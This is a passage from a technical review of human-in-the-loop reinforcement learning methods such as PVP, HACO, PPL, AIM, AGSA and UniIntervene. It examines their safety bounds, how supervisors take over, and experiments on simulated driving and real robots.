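HACO's and EGPO's proofs also require the supervisor's error rate to be small in every state. No driver can satisfy this a metre from a barrier at full speed, where every action leads to a crash. The assumption is reasonable only if the supervisor always takes over before the car reaches such a state, which is part of what the bound is supposed to show. PVP's proof avoids this problem by using averages, but using averages is also why its takeover term needs the stronger assumption.

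### Why the bounds stop when the supervisor leaves

All three bounds apply to the mixed policy. Suppose again that 5% of the agent's actions are dangerous and the human intercepts all but one in 50 of them. PVP's bound during training is then 0.14. If the agent later drives alone and 5% of its actions are still dangerous, the discounted count is 0.05/0.01 = 5, about 36 times that bound. Without a supervisor, $\kappa$ is the agent's own rate of dangerous actions, so the formula no longer provides information about its safety.

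The bounds hold even if the agent learns nothing. If every action it proposed were dangerous, a human who let through only one in 1,000 would drive almost all the time and keep the count at or below 0.2. EGPO's agent without a limit on takeovers came close to this case.

A safety guarantee for the finished agent also requires assumptions about learning, as in the 2021 work on advantage-based intervention. The proofs for EGPO, HACO and PVP don't include such assumptions, so evidence of how safely their agents drive alone has to come from test episodes.

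## How the outcome depends on the human

The bounds on training safety describe the supervisor by two error rates, but what the agent learns depends on much more, including how often and for how long the supervisor takes over.

### Few long takeovers or many short ones

Li and colleagues asked HACO's supervisors to try two styles of takeover. When the supervisors took over often and briefly, the agent reached its destination in 83% of test episodes, with an average return of 349. When they took over rarely but drove for a long stretch each time, the agent reached its destination in 40% of episodes, with an average return of 220, though this style had only one run.

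They attribute this to the takeover cost becoming sparse. If a person drives 300 steps in total, HACO applies the cost 30 times when those steps are split into takeovers of ten steps, but only five times when they are split into takeovers of 60. The comparison of actions applies to all 300 steps either way, so human driving gains just as much value while the agent has much less reason to avoid takeovers. This makes HACO somewhat more like the version without a takeover cost, which never reached its destination.

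The long style also covers fewer mistakes. Five takeovers show how to recover from only five situations, and most of their 60 steps come after the danger has passed, on stretches of road that an ordinary recording would also cover. PVP has no takeover cost, but this second problem should still affect it. Nobody has tested PVP with different styles of takeover.

Takeovers can be too short. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) describes an imitation method that also learns to predict when a human would take over. Limiting human intervention to 1,500 frames reduced the method's performance, possibly below that of the model it was meant to improve. The paper suggests that the limit left too little human data for the predictions, since interventions in the dataset averaged 2,000 to 3,000 frames.

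*Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study, a series of experiments with 40 participants. One experiment tested whether the supervisor has to watch all the time. The same people supervised training in a continuous mode, where they watched all 500 episodes, and in an intermittent mode, where they watched 30 out of every 100 and the monitors were switched off in between. They controlled 25% of steps in the continuous mode and 15% in the intermittent mode, and they reported a lower workload in the intermittent mode.

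Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the agents learned under continuous and intermittent supervision. But in episodes without human guidance, the average reward was −0.26 with continuous supervision and −0.42 with intermittent (p = 0.064). That gap is about as large as the spread between participants, so a real difference seems quite possible.

Their agents also received the environment's reward and kept learning from it while the monitors were off. A PVP agent doesn't receive that reward, so if it crashed with nobody watching, the steps before the crash would go into the buffer without a negative label.

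### Wheel, keyboard and gamepad

Peng and colleagues trained HACO and PVP agents in MetaDrive with three control devices, for 40,000 steps each.

| Device | HACO success rate | HACO takeover rate | PVP success rate | PVP takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.355 | 53% | 0.808 | 26% |
| Keyboard | 0.139 | 48% | 0.857 | 37% |
| Gamepad | 0.000 | 71% | 0.920 | 19% |

One proposed explanation for HACO's results is that each device tends to produce different actions. People push a gamepad's stick to its limits, which produces extreme steering and throttle values. Each key press changes the value by a small increment, so extremes are rarer with a keyboard, and they are rarer still with a wheel. Because HACO's value estimates have no limit, it keeps reinforcing these extreme actions.

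A simplified critic shows why extreme actions could do so much damage. Suppose its value estimate is a straight line in the steering angle, with slope $k$. On one takeover step, HACO's comparison loss is

$$w\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)=-w\,k\,(a_h-a_n)$$

The further the human's action is from the agent's, the harder the loss pushes the slope up. If the agent proposes 0.1, the loss pushes 4.5 times as hard for a human action of 1.0 as for one of 0.3, and it never stops pushing. PVP stops when $k(a_h-a_n)=2$, because the values then match its labels exactly. The slope therefore settles at about 2.2 for the human action of 1.0 and at 10 for 0.3, so a more extreme human action makes PVP's values less steep.

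The explanation fits the order of HACO's results, but every result in the table except PVP with a keyboard apparently comes from a single run. HACO's success rate with a wheel also differs more between the two studies (0.83 and 0.355) than it does between the three devices here. Peng and colleagues do not say which participant trained which agent, so differences between people could account for part of any difference between devices. They also do not report how often the stick was at its limit. Running HACO with the stick's range restricted in software would test the explanation directly.

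PVP with the plain CQL term also did badly in CARLA, where people used a steering wheel, so unbounded values seem to hurt performance even without a gamepad.

The device can also determine when a takeover begins and ends. PVP's supervisors held down a button for as long as they wanted control. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, a takeover started when the person turned the wheel by more than five degrees and ended when they kept the wheel still for 0.2 seconds. Someone holding the wheel steady through a long bend could therefore hand control back without meaning to.

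### Taking over too late or too early

Suppose a car approaches a queue of traffic. The agent would start braking at 25 metres, which is soon enough, but a nervous supervisor takes over at 40 metres. PVP assigns −1 to the agent's proposal to hold its speed, although nothing was wrong with it. If another agent starts braking only at 12 metres and a slow supervisor takes over at 10, PVP assigns −1 to the agent's braking. The earlier steps, when the agent should have braked but did not, get no label.

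Early takeovers at least produce consistent labels. If the supervisor always brakes at 40 metres, the agent learns to do the same, which may be what that person wants. Late takeovers are worse because they penalize the right response. HACO's cosine cost reduces that penalty when the agent's action resembles the human's, but PVP has no equivalent.

A person driving a car cannot judge each action the agent proposes. *MILE* (2025), a paper on robot learning, models people as intervening when they predict that the robot is about to fail, without seeing its current action. The supervisors in PVP's driving experiments also could not see the agent's proposed actions, to which PVP assigned a value of −1 during takeovers.

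Some methods try to apply the human's correction to the earlier mistake that prompted it. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user stops the robot and says what it should have done, and a language model relabels only the robot's actions in a short window before the stop. PVP could use a similar window to mark actions as bad, much as RLIF penalizes the step before a takeover. But PVP would have no good actions to replace them with, because the human had not yet taken over.

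*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) builds delay into a version of HG-DAgger. It assumes that the expert has an internal measure of how bad an action is and steps in when that measure passes a threshold. A focused expert has a low threshold and reacts promptly, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all. The paper models human delay but does not measure it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report how late their supervisors intervened, or whether they became slower during a session.

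*Q-OIL* (2026) analyzes human interventions in robot manipulation and finds that people step in when the robot stops making progress, and that their corrections are often not the best available. According to the paper, commonly used simulated humans do not behave this way. A takeover after a stall is hard to blame on a single action, because each of the robot's small movements may have been harmless.

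### Bad corrections

If the human swerves too hard around a cone and nearly hits the car in the next lane, PVP still assigns a label of +1 to both the swerve and the steering back.

Later experience can lower the value of a human action such as the swerve, but not below the value of the agent action it replaced, as long as values stay between the labels. The value of a human action settles roughly halfway between its label of +1 and its TD target. Even if the swerve's target were −1, the lowest label, its value would settle at about 0, while the value of the agent's proposed action would be −1.

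Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the human always demonstrates desirable actions. They say that an appendix shows how poor human behavior damages learning, but the appendix only bounds the number of violations during training and includes no experiment with bad demonstrations. They propose defining a simple cost in the training environment and using constrained optimization to penalize bad demonstrations. That would probably help, but the agent would again be learning from a hand-written signal.

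Wu and colleagues rely on the environment's reward to decide how far to trust the human. Their agent learns partly by imitating human actions, and the weight on imitation is roughly

$$\omega=\lambda^k\big(\max(e^{\Delta},1)-1\big),\qquad \Delta=Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_n)$$

where $k$ counts training episodes and $\lambda$ is slightly below 1, so that trust in the human declines over time. If the critic values the human's action 0.5 above the agent's, the weight early in training is about 0.65. If it values the human's action lower, the weight is zero and the agent does not imitate it. Proxy values cannot do this job, because they rank the human's action higher by construction.

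In tests on new driving scenarios, the agent with this weighting completed every run. A version with a fixed weight completed 65%, while an agent trained without a human completed 85%. Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions made the agent less robust. The percentages are consistent with 26 test runs per method, so the gap between 65% and 85% would be five runs.

They also compared supervisors who had practised in the simulator for 30 minutes with supervisors who had not. The average training reward was −0.21 with practised supervisors and −0.48 with unpractised ones. Because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), they conclude that their method does not require a particularly skilled supervisor. But the gap is more than one and a half times the spread within either group, and a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a small experiment.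 They also found no significant difference between people with and without a driving licence.

### When the human does nothing

PVP treats the absence of a takeover as agreement. But the agent's buffer records a step the same way whether the supervisor approved, looked away or could not decide in time.

Suppose the agent passes a cyclist far too closely, and the road beyond has a value of 0.9. If the supervisor always takes over, the close pass has a value of −1. If they miss half of these passes and every record has equal weight, the value settles at (−1 + 0.9)/2 = −0.05. If they miss nine in ten, it rises to 0.71, and the agent has little reason to leave more room. PVP reduces this effect by sampling equally from its two buffers, which gives rare takeovers extra weight. But each missed pass still raises the value of the same bad action, so the errors don't average out as random ones might.

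*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that methods of this kind assume people can accurately judge when a correction is needed. They also assume that people's threshold for stepping in does not depend on how the robot behaves. If supervisors relax after watching half an hour of good driving, some of the fall in takeovers during training may reflect growing trust instead of better driving. Unlike the takeover rate alone, test episodes without a human avoid this problem.

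Peng and colleagues say that one limitation of PVP is that it needs an attentive human. They propose shortening the supervision by training and evaluating the agent in the background, or calling the human only when the agent is uncertain. The second option would partly automate the decision about when the human takes over.

### Five students and a questionnaire

All of PVP's results come from five college students aged 20 to 30. They all had a driving licence and experience with video games, and had practised with every device and environment beforehand. They were paid, and they did the experiments in random order so that their growing skill would not favour one method.

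The researchers told participants to bring the car safely to its destination while respecting traffic rules and human preferences. They encouraged participants to take over if they saw danger, a broken rule or anything they would not have done themselves. Participants also knew how the researchers calculated the success rate and the share of the route completed, although the agent never received those scores.

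Participants then gave each agent scores from 1 to 5 for compliance, performance and their own stress. Compliance meant that the agent did what the participant intended, and performance meant that it learned quickly and solved the task. A higher stress score meant that the participant was more relaxed.

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |
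| IWR | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 0.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 0.9 |

PVP's lead over HACO is large on all three scales, but the questionnaire may have widened it. Its examples of bad behavior include an agent that forgets what it has learned, one that never learns to accelerate, and one that oscillates. These are the faults Peng and colleagues had seen in HACO and designed PVP to remove. (The averages also cannot come from one answer per person, since five whole numbers never average 3.7. Perhaps some participants rated a method more than once.)

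We can learn little from five people this similar about how results vary between supervisors. If one driver in five were bad at supervising, a random group of five would still have a 33% chance of including none of them, and this group was not random. We also can't tell how PVP would do with older drivers, people who have never held a gamepad, or anyone who skipped the practice. PVP's success rate was only 0.17 in the later study with inexperienced students, but that study also added control delays, so we don't know how much of the poor result was due to inexperience.

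### Correcting recordings, with an imperfect reward (ICoPro)

Peng and colleagues also note that PVP cannot be used for tasks people are unable to demonstrate. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduces ICoPro, a method that requires less of the person. The agent acts alone, and the human then watches short recordings. The human picks a moment in the recording and names a better action, or passes if everything looks fine. The agent also receives a rough reward, called a proxy reward, which is unrelated to PVP's proxy values. The idea is that the human and the reward will usually be wrong in different situations, so each can correct some of the other's errors.

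Each round of training has three phases:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the human corrects a sample of recorded segments, at most 1% of all steps.
2. The critic trains on the corrections alone until it prefers the human's action in 98% of the corrected states.
3. The critic trains on the rough reward by TD learning while continuing to train on the corrections.

The loss for a correction $a_h$ is

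$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_h,a)\big]-Q(s,a_h)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the human's action and 0.05 for every other action. If the human's action has a value of 0.50 and the best alternative 0.48, the loss is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. It disappears once the human's action leads by 0.05. PVP fixes the values themselves at +1 and −1, whereas this loss only fixes their order, so it works with rewards of any size.

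In states without a correction, the third phase uses the critic's preferred action as a substitute label. This reduces the number of corrections needed and stabilizes training, but it also treats a missing correction as mild approval. In most of the experiments the labeler could correct only one step per segment, so the agent's own choice could become the label for any other mistakes in that segment.

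Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari games and a simple highway simulator, mostly with trained programs in place of human labelers. The table gives average scores with the larger number of corrections for three of the games.

| Learner | Boxing | Seaquest | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated labeler | 66 | 1,072 | 26,866 |
| ICoPro | 62 | 1,275 | 23,344 |
| Reward only | 2 | 707 | 19,414 |
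| Corrections only (adapted HG-DAgger) | 25 | 790 | 13,259 |
| Adapted PVP without reward | 8 | 636 | 8,503 |
| Adapted PVP with reward | 13 | 771 | 7,729 |

ICoPro did better than learning from either source of information alone, and in Seaquest it beat its labeler. Jiang and colleagues blame PVP's poor scores on its fixed labels, which cannot adapt to the scale of the reward. This can explain at most part of the result, because PVP also did badly without a reward. The setup also did not suit PVP. People controlled between 19% and 37% of steps in PVP's own MetaDrive runs, while labels here covered at most 1%. The game also never executed the corrections, so the buffer contained no examples of what happens after one.

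Jiang and colleagues then tested ICoPro with worse corrections. It performed well when fewer than a quarter of the labeler's actions were random, and it still did much better than the labeler when half were. It also overcame the limits of weaker labelers in most cases. But extra labels from a weak labeler tended to make the agent worse, while extra labels with random errors mostly made the results less variable. A supervisor's consistent bad habits may therefore be more harmful than occasional slips. In the tests with random errors, the simulated labeler still identified exactly which step most needed correcting, which a person can't be expected to do.

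A test with real human labels used 500 corrections per task. On the highway, the only reward was a penalty for crashing, and the instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible. The agent averaged a speed of 29.0 out of a maximum of 30 and crashed in 22% of episodes. A behavioral clone trained on the same corrections averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41%. Training on the reward alone never produced this fast overtaking.

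People who review recordings have time to find the step that went wrong, unlike a supervisor at the wheel, but nobody protects the agent while it collects the recordings. ICoPro also works only with a short list of possible actions, such as changing lanes or speeding up, so it could not directly replace PVP for continuous steering.

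## Reducing the supervision required, and the move to real robots

PVP's supervisor has to watch every step of training, even though they drove on only 37% of steps in the main experiment. Some later methods make watching easier. Others reduce the supervisor's work by letting the agent ask for help or by handing most takeovers to another program.

HAIM-DRL, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, does neither. Huang and colleagues say it reduces the human's mental load, but it does so through a takeover cost like HACO's, which helps only once the agent has learned to need fewer takeovers. A person still watches all of the training, and the agent still learns from HACO's kind of proxy values. The method also adds a cost for disturbing traffic, which assumes that another driver's acceleration depends only on the gap ahead, the difference in speed and that driver's own speed.

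*Sky-Drive* (2025), a paper about a driving simulation platform, reports success rates of 0.38 for HAIM-DRL and 0.35 for HACO. The gap is small, and the HACO figure may not come from a new run, because HACO's original CARLA experiment also had a success rate of 0.35.

### Showing the human where the car is heading

In predictive preference learning (PPL), Cai and colleagues show the car's expected path as a row of dots on the supervisor's screen. Once a second, a program calculates where the car would go over the next ten steps if it kept repeating the action the agent just proposed. If the dots run into a cone, the human takes over for the next ten steps. Otherwise, the agent keeps control.

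People who can see a crash coming a second ahead can take over earlier, but this creates a gap in the training data. The car no longer gets close to the cone it would have hit, so people never demonstrate what to do that close to it, and the agent may well end up there when it drives alone.

PPL fills the gap with predicted states. If the human chose $a_h$ over the agent's $a_n$ in state $s$, the method assumes that they would make the same choice in each of the first $L$ states on the predicted path. Training minimizes

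$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_n(a_h|\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_n(a_n|\tilde s)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_n(a_h|s)\big]$$

where $\tilde s$ is a predicted state, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta=0.1$. The first term makes the human action more probable relative to the overridden action. If the policy considers the overridden action ten times as likely, this term is 0.81. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally likely and to 0.58 when the human action is ten times as likely. The second term is ordinary behavior cloning on the states where the human actually drove.

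PPL uses neither proxy values nor TD learning. It applies the effect of a takeover to the states the car would have reached without the human, whereas PVP propagates that effect back to states the car has already passed through.

The new assumption is that one correction suits several later moments. A gentle turn may clear the cone now but be far too weak when the car is a metre away. Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's loss of return compared with the human is at most of the order of

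$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the copied corrections differ from what the human would really do, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the predicted states differ from those the agent visits alone. A larger $L$ increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. The bound omits the constants, so we can't use it to choose $L$. In MetaDrive, $L=4$, or 0.4 seconds, worked best, and much longer horizons made the agent worse.

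With real people as supervisors, PPL reached a success rate of 0.76 in 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. PVP reached 0.46 in the same number of steps. In a separate set of runs, a driving program supervised PPL, which reached 0.81 with 1,800 expert steps. The 12-minute and 1,800-step figures therefore come from different experiments.

The runs with the program show that PPL needs both terms of its loss. Removing the preference term cut the success rate from 0.81 to 0.42, and removing the cloning term, which keeps the policy close to the expert's driving, cut it to 0.04. Replacing the overridden actions with random ones cut it to 0.38, so it matters that the agent learns to avoid its own mistakes and not just any bad action. These runs give little evidence of how much the dots help a person, because a program doesn't have to guess where the car is heading.

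By default, the path comes from running the simulator ahead, which is impossible with a real car. Cai and colleagues also tried a simple model of the car's own motion, and the success rate was nearly the same, at 0.78. But this model treats all other road users as stationary, so the path can look safe when another car is about to pull out across it, and the supervisor still has to watch the road the whole time.

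### Letting the agent ask for help

The adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) keeps PVP's proxy values but uses them to decide when the agent should ask for help. In this method, Cai and colleagues reverse the labels, so that a high value predicts a takeover:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)+1\big)^2+f(a_n,a_h)\,\big(Q(s,a_n)-1\big)^2\Big]$$

The human's action gets the label −1. The agent's action gets +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a set amount ($f = 1$), and no label otherwise. The agent's action comes from its current policy, so a mistake no longer gets the +1 label once the agent stops making it. As in PVP, a TD loss spreads the values to earlier steps, which should let the agent ask for help before it gets into trouble.

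(The TD target in the paper uses the next action with the highest value, as PVP's does. With the labels reversed, that is the action most likely to need a takeover, even if the agent would never choose it. The program presumably uses the agent's own next action, since otherwise the warnings would hardly fade as the agent improved.)

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The expert watches the first two drives and takes over when necessary. These takeovers provide the first labels.
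2. The agent then drives unwatched and asks for help when the value of its proposed action exceeds a threshold.
3. The expert drives until the agent's proposals are close enough to the expert's own actions.
4. The agent's policy learns by imitating the expert's actions, while the proxy values only control the requests.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the values in the agent's recorded driving, so about 5% of recorded states lie above it, however well or badly the agent drives. If the agent is in danger in 20% of states early in training, at least three quarters of those states will not trigger a request, although a takeover already under way may carry the car through some of them. If the agent is later in danger in only 1% of states, it will still request help in harmless ones.

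AIM's supervisors have all been programs. The main expert, trained for 20 million steps, reaches its destination in 84% of MetaDrive episodes. AIM's agents reached 82% after 7,700 steps of driving, 1,900 of which involved the expert. PVP's agents reached 62% after 2,000 steps. In MiniGrid, AIM reached 63% and PVP 34%.

Every PVP step counts against the shared budget of 2,000 expert steps, so AIM's agents got nearly four times as much driving as PVP's. AIM also used far more demonstrations, whereas PVP's expert drove for only about 400 steps. AIM is the better choice if watching for a minute is as much of a burden on the expert as driving for a minute, but not if giving demonstrations is the main burden.

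Removing the TD loss lowered AIM's success rate in MetaDrive to 57%, and using the labels as rewards lowered it to 61%. Propagated proxy values therefore seem useful for deciding when to request human help, even when they aren't used to train the policy.

AIM assumes that the expert can take over correctly as soon as the agent asks. A program can do this, but a person who has been looking elsewhere may not be able to. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of human participants is a limitation.

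### A gate that learns from human feedback

Agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA) lets the agent request help from people who may be poor drivers. Xue and colleagues train a separate program, the gate, to choose between requesting a takeover and leaving the agent in control. The gate picks the option with the higher estimated long-term value.

After each request, the person does three things:

- They judge whether the situation needed a takeover.
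- They drive for a fixed number of steps.
- They say whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one, worse or about equal.

A reward model learns from the comparisons. It assigns a score to each step, and if two stretches $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ have total scores $R(\sigma)$ and $R(\sigma')$, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$P(\sigma\succ\sigma')=\frac{e^{R(\sigma)}}{e^{R(\sigma)}+e^{R(\sigma')}}$$

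For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. The gate's own reward combines these scores with the person's judgment of each request.

AGSA's agent gets a reward of −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for every other step it drives, as in RLIF. It doesn't learn from the human's actions, so it never copies a novice's clumsy swerve. AGSA has no equivalent of PVP's labels for human and overridden actions, but its learned values still come entirely from takeovers, so they are proxy values in a broad sense. A parked car also gets 0, so the gate has to request takeovers when the car stalls as well as when it is in danger.

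Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with the inexperienced students and control delays described earlier. After 20,000 steps, its agents succeeded in 40% of test episodes, compared with 17% for PVP and 19% for RLIF. The students rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5 for AGSA and 4.5 for PVP. However, AGSA's agents did not drive safely, with a test safety cost of 5.78 per episode, about the same as PVP's 6.05 and higher than RLIF's 3.90.

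In three simulated walking and running tasks, programs of varying skill replaced the human supervisors. AGSA averaged normalized scores of 94, 118 and 87, compared with 92, 83 and 16 for RLIF. But the programs based their preferences on the environment's reward, which a person cannot see, so their feedback was probably more reliable than a person's.

These tasks also showed that long takeovers can hurt performance. When Xue and colleagues increased the length of each takeover from four steps to ten, the average score on the Hopper task fell from 94 to 31. HACO also did worse with long takeovers, but its takeover cost cannot explain this drop. Xue and colleagues suggest that long takeovers change which states the agent trains on, and that unskilled supervisors may end an episode early.

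AGSA replaces the assumption that people drive well with the assumption that they judge well. Xue and colleagues prove that, during training, the mixed policy's return is at least that of the better driver, human or agent, minus

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's largest error for any action in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is 20,000 times the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the bound provides no information unless the error is below 0.005 everywhere. A reward model trained on a few comparisons by tired novices is unlikely to be that accurate.

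### The cost of a missed request

The methods save different kinds of human effort. The table shows the MetaDrive runs, with PVP's result from the same study below each method.

| Method | Supervisor | Total steps | Steps needing the supervisor's attention | Steps driven by the supervisor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | People | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,900 | 0.76 |
| PVP | People | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,900 | 0.46 |
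| AIM | Program | 7,700 | 1,900 | up to 1,900 | 0.82 |
| PVP | Program | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 0.62 |
| AGSA | Novices, with delays | 20,000 | 7,900 | not given | 0.40 |
| PVP | Novices, with delays | 20,000 | 20,000 | not given | 0.17 |

AIM and AGSA reduce the attention required of the supervisor by leaving the agent unwatched, so nobody stops a dangerous action if the program fails to alert the supervisor. In the earlier example, the attentive supervisor missed one in 50 of the agent's dangerous actions, which let through one per 1,000 steps. A program that missed one in five would let through ten per 1,000 steps.

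PVP's bound on dangerous actions during training also applies to a gated agent if $\kappa$ includes the gate's misses. With a takeover rate of 24% and a human error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.12 with the attentive supervisor and 1.02 with the gate.

The AGSA study found no such increase during training. Xue and colleagues recorded 51 safety events with AGSA, compared with 64 for PVP and 63 for RLIF, where people watched throughout. But the delays and the students' inexperience made the human supervisors less effective than usual. Three other rules for calling the human led to 55, 66 and 74 events, so less supervision was not always safer. A comparison with practised supervisors and no delays would be a harder test for AGSA.

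Missed requests are also harder to correct than unnecessary ones. In AGSA, the person rates each request after the gate makes it. An unnecessary request gets a poor rating, but if the gate makes no request while the car drives toward a cone, there is nothing to rate. The reward model might still give that driving a low score, but it learns from stretches that people drove, and Xue and colleagues report that it does not generalize accurately to the agent's own actions. The agent gets 0 for the dangerous action, the same as for a safe one.

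AIM can also miss mistakes. A mistake that triggers no request gets no label, so the proxy values can identify it only if they generalize from takeovers in other states. Cai and colleagues measured how often the agent's action differed from the expert's in states where the expert would brake or turn sharply. This rate fell faster with AIM than with two methods that ask for help when the agent is uncertain, and after about 5,000 steps it was close to PVP's. The rate is a useful measure of the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't show how many AIM caught.

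Even a correct request for help can come too late for a person who isn't watching. At 29 km/h, a car travels 16 metres in the two seconds someone might need to look up and understand the scene. AIM's programs react at once, and people in the AGSA study could pause the simulator, but a real car would have to ask earlier, when danger is harder to recognize. That would probably mean more unnecessary requests.

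### PVP on physical robots

Takeovers are easier to try on a slow robot that can stop safely than on a car. Peng and colleagues trained two such robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. They used PVP4Real, the version of PVP with an added cloning term, so proxy values still help to train the policy. A person watched throughout and corrected the robots with a joystick.

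In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting obstacles or people. Its policy started untrained and took color and depth images as input. In the other task, each robot had to follow a person across an empty parking lot at a distance of about four metres. Existing software located the person in the camera image, so the policy received only the position and size of a box around them.

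The robots took five steps per second. Each training run lasted 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including hardware and training delays. Peng and colleagues ran each test 20 times and compared the results with those of behavior cloning.

| Test | PVP4Real | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no obstacles | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Corridor, fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
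| Corridor, walking person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Corridor, emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Following, delivery robot (average of four tests) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Following, Go2 (average of five tests) | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The largest difference came when the person walked off sharply to one side, which never happened in training. The Go2 trained with PVP4Real kept following in all 20 trials, while the cloned policy failed in all 20. Peng and colleagues explain that the recordings used for cloning rarely showed the robot losing sight of the person, while the takeover data included recoveries from such situations.

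Twenty successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. That rate might be acceptable for a robot following someone across an empty parking lot, but not for one that has to stop for pedestrians.

The robot experiments also don't show how much the proxy values contributed. PVP4Real also imitates the human's actions during takeovers. HG-DAgger does only that, so it would be the natural comparison. On the robots, Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with behavioral cloning from about 2,000 steps of recorded driving. In MetaDrive, with a program as the supervisor, they found that PVP4Real needed fewer expert interventions than PVP, but they published those results only as curves.

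PVP4Real relies more on good human driving than PVP does, because it copies the human's actions directly as well as giving them high values. It also still requires a person to watch throughout training. Constant supervision is less of a burden when training takes seven minutes, but a harder task would probably take much longer.

### Handing most takeovers to a program

Robot arms often fail without doing anything dangerous. An arm may push a memory module against the edge of its slot for several seconds until a person intervenes. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a program detects such stalls and makes most of the corrections itself.

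The program predicts what the camera will show after the arm's next action and estimates how far the task has progressed, as a value $V$ between 0 and 1. It then calculates a risk from the last $K$ steps:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the progress expected per step, and $\gamma_r$ makes older steps count for less. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02, $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, and the value has not changed for five steps. The risk is 0.057 if the value is stuck at 0.3, but only 0.008 if it is stuck at 0.9. The lower risk at high values prevents needless takeovers near the end of a task, but it could make the program slow to detect an insertion that jams at the last moment.

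When the risk is high enough, the program searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar failure and the more promising state that followed it. A second policy, trained by behavior cloning, then moves the arm towards that state.

Deng and colleagues call the source of these progress values a "proxy value function", but it differs from PVP's. They train it beforehand on complete attempts. The value rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stays at 0 throughout a failed one. Takeovers don't set the values. The method is also not reward-free, because the arm's own policy learns from a reward for completing the task.

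On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 34.3% of steps with HIL-SERL, which relies on a person for every correction, and 14.6% with UniIntervene, with a reduction on every task. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test episodes per task, the difference is seven successes in 100 attempts and could be chance.

This division of work makes sense for safety. If the program misses a stall, the robot wastes a few seconds. But an arm moving quickly towards a collision may appear to be making good progress, so a person still has to watch for danger. Deng and colleagues also note that badly calibrated values could trigger a correction too early or too late, and that the memory may not help with unfamiliar failures.

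*UniIntervene++* further reduces human control, to 0.77% of steps. A scheduler chooses among the learning policy, a controller that moves the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program that combines ready-made movements such as opening the gripper. It learns this choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for using help or taking a long time.

Constant help could prevent the policy from practising and hide whether it had improved. The system therefore makes the policy act alone from time to time. It lengthens these periods after several good attempts in a row and shortens them after a safety failure or a large deviation from the demonstrated path. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

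The success rate averaged 90% over the five tasks, compared with 84% for both HIL-SERL and the original UniIntervene. UniIntervene had outperformed HIL-SERL in the earlier paper, but only three of the tasks appear in both papers. On two of these, UniIntervene's rates of human control, 15.8% and 10.9%, are the same in both papers, so they may not come from new runs.

Programs provide most of the help in UniIntervene++, and together with the human they controlled 56% of training steps. When the researchers removed the task-specific program, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the human's work has therefore moved from correcting the arm to writing that program. Neither paper compares its method with PVP. In both, a person remains available to override the robot in an emergency, and the 0.77% includes only the steps that person controlled, not the time they spent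 watching.
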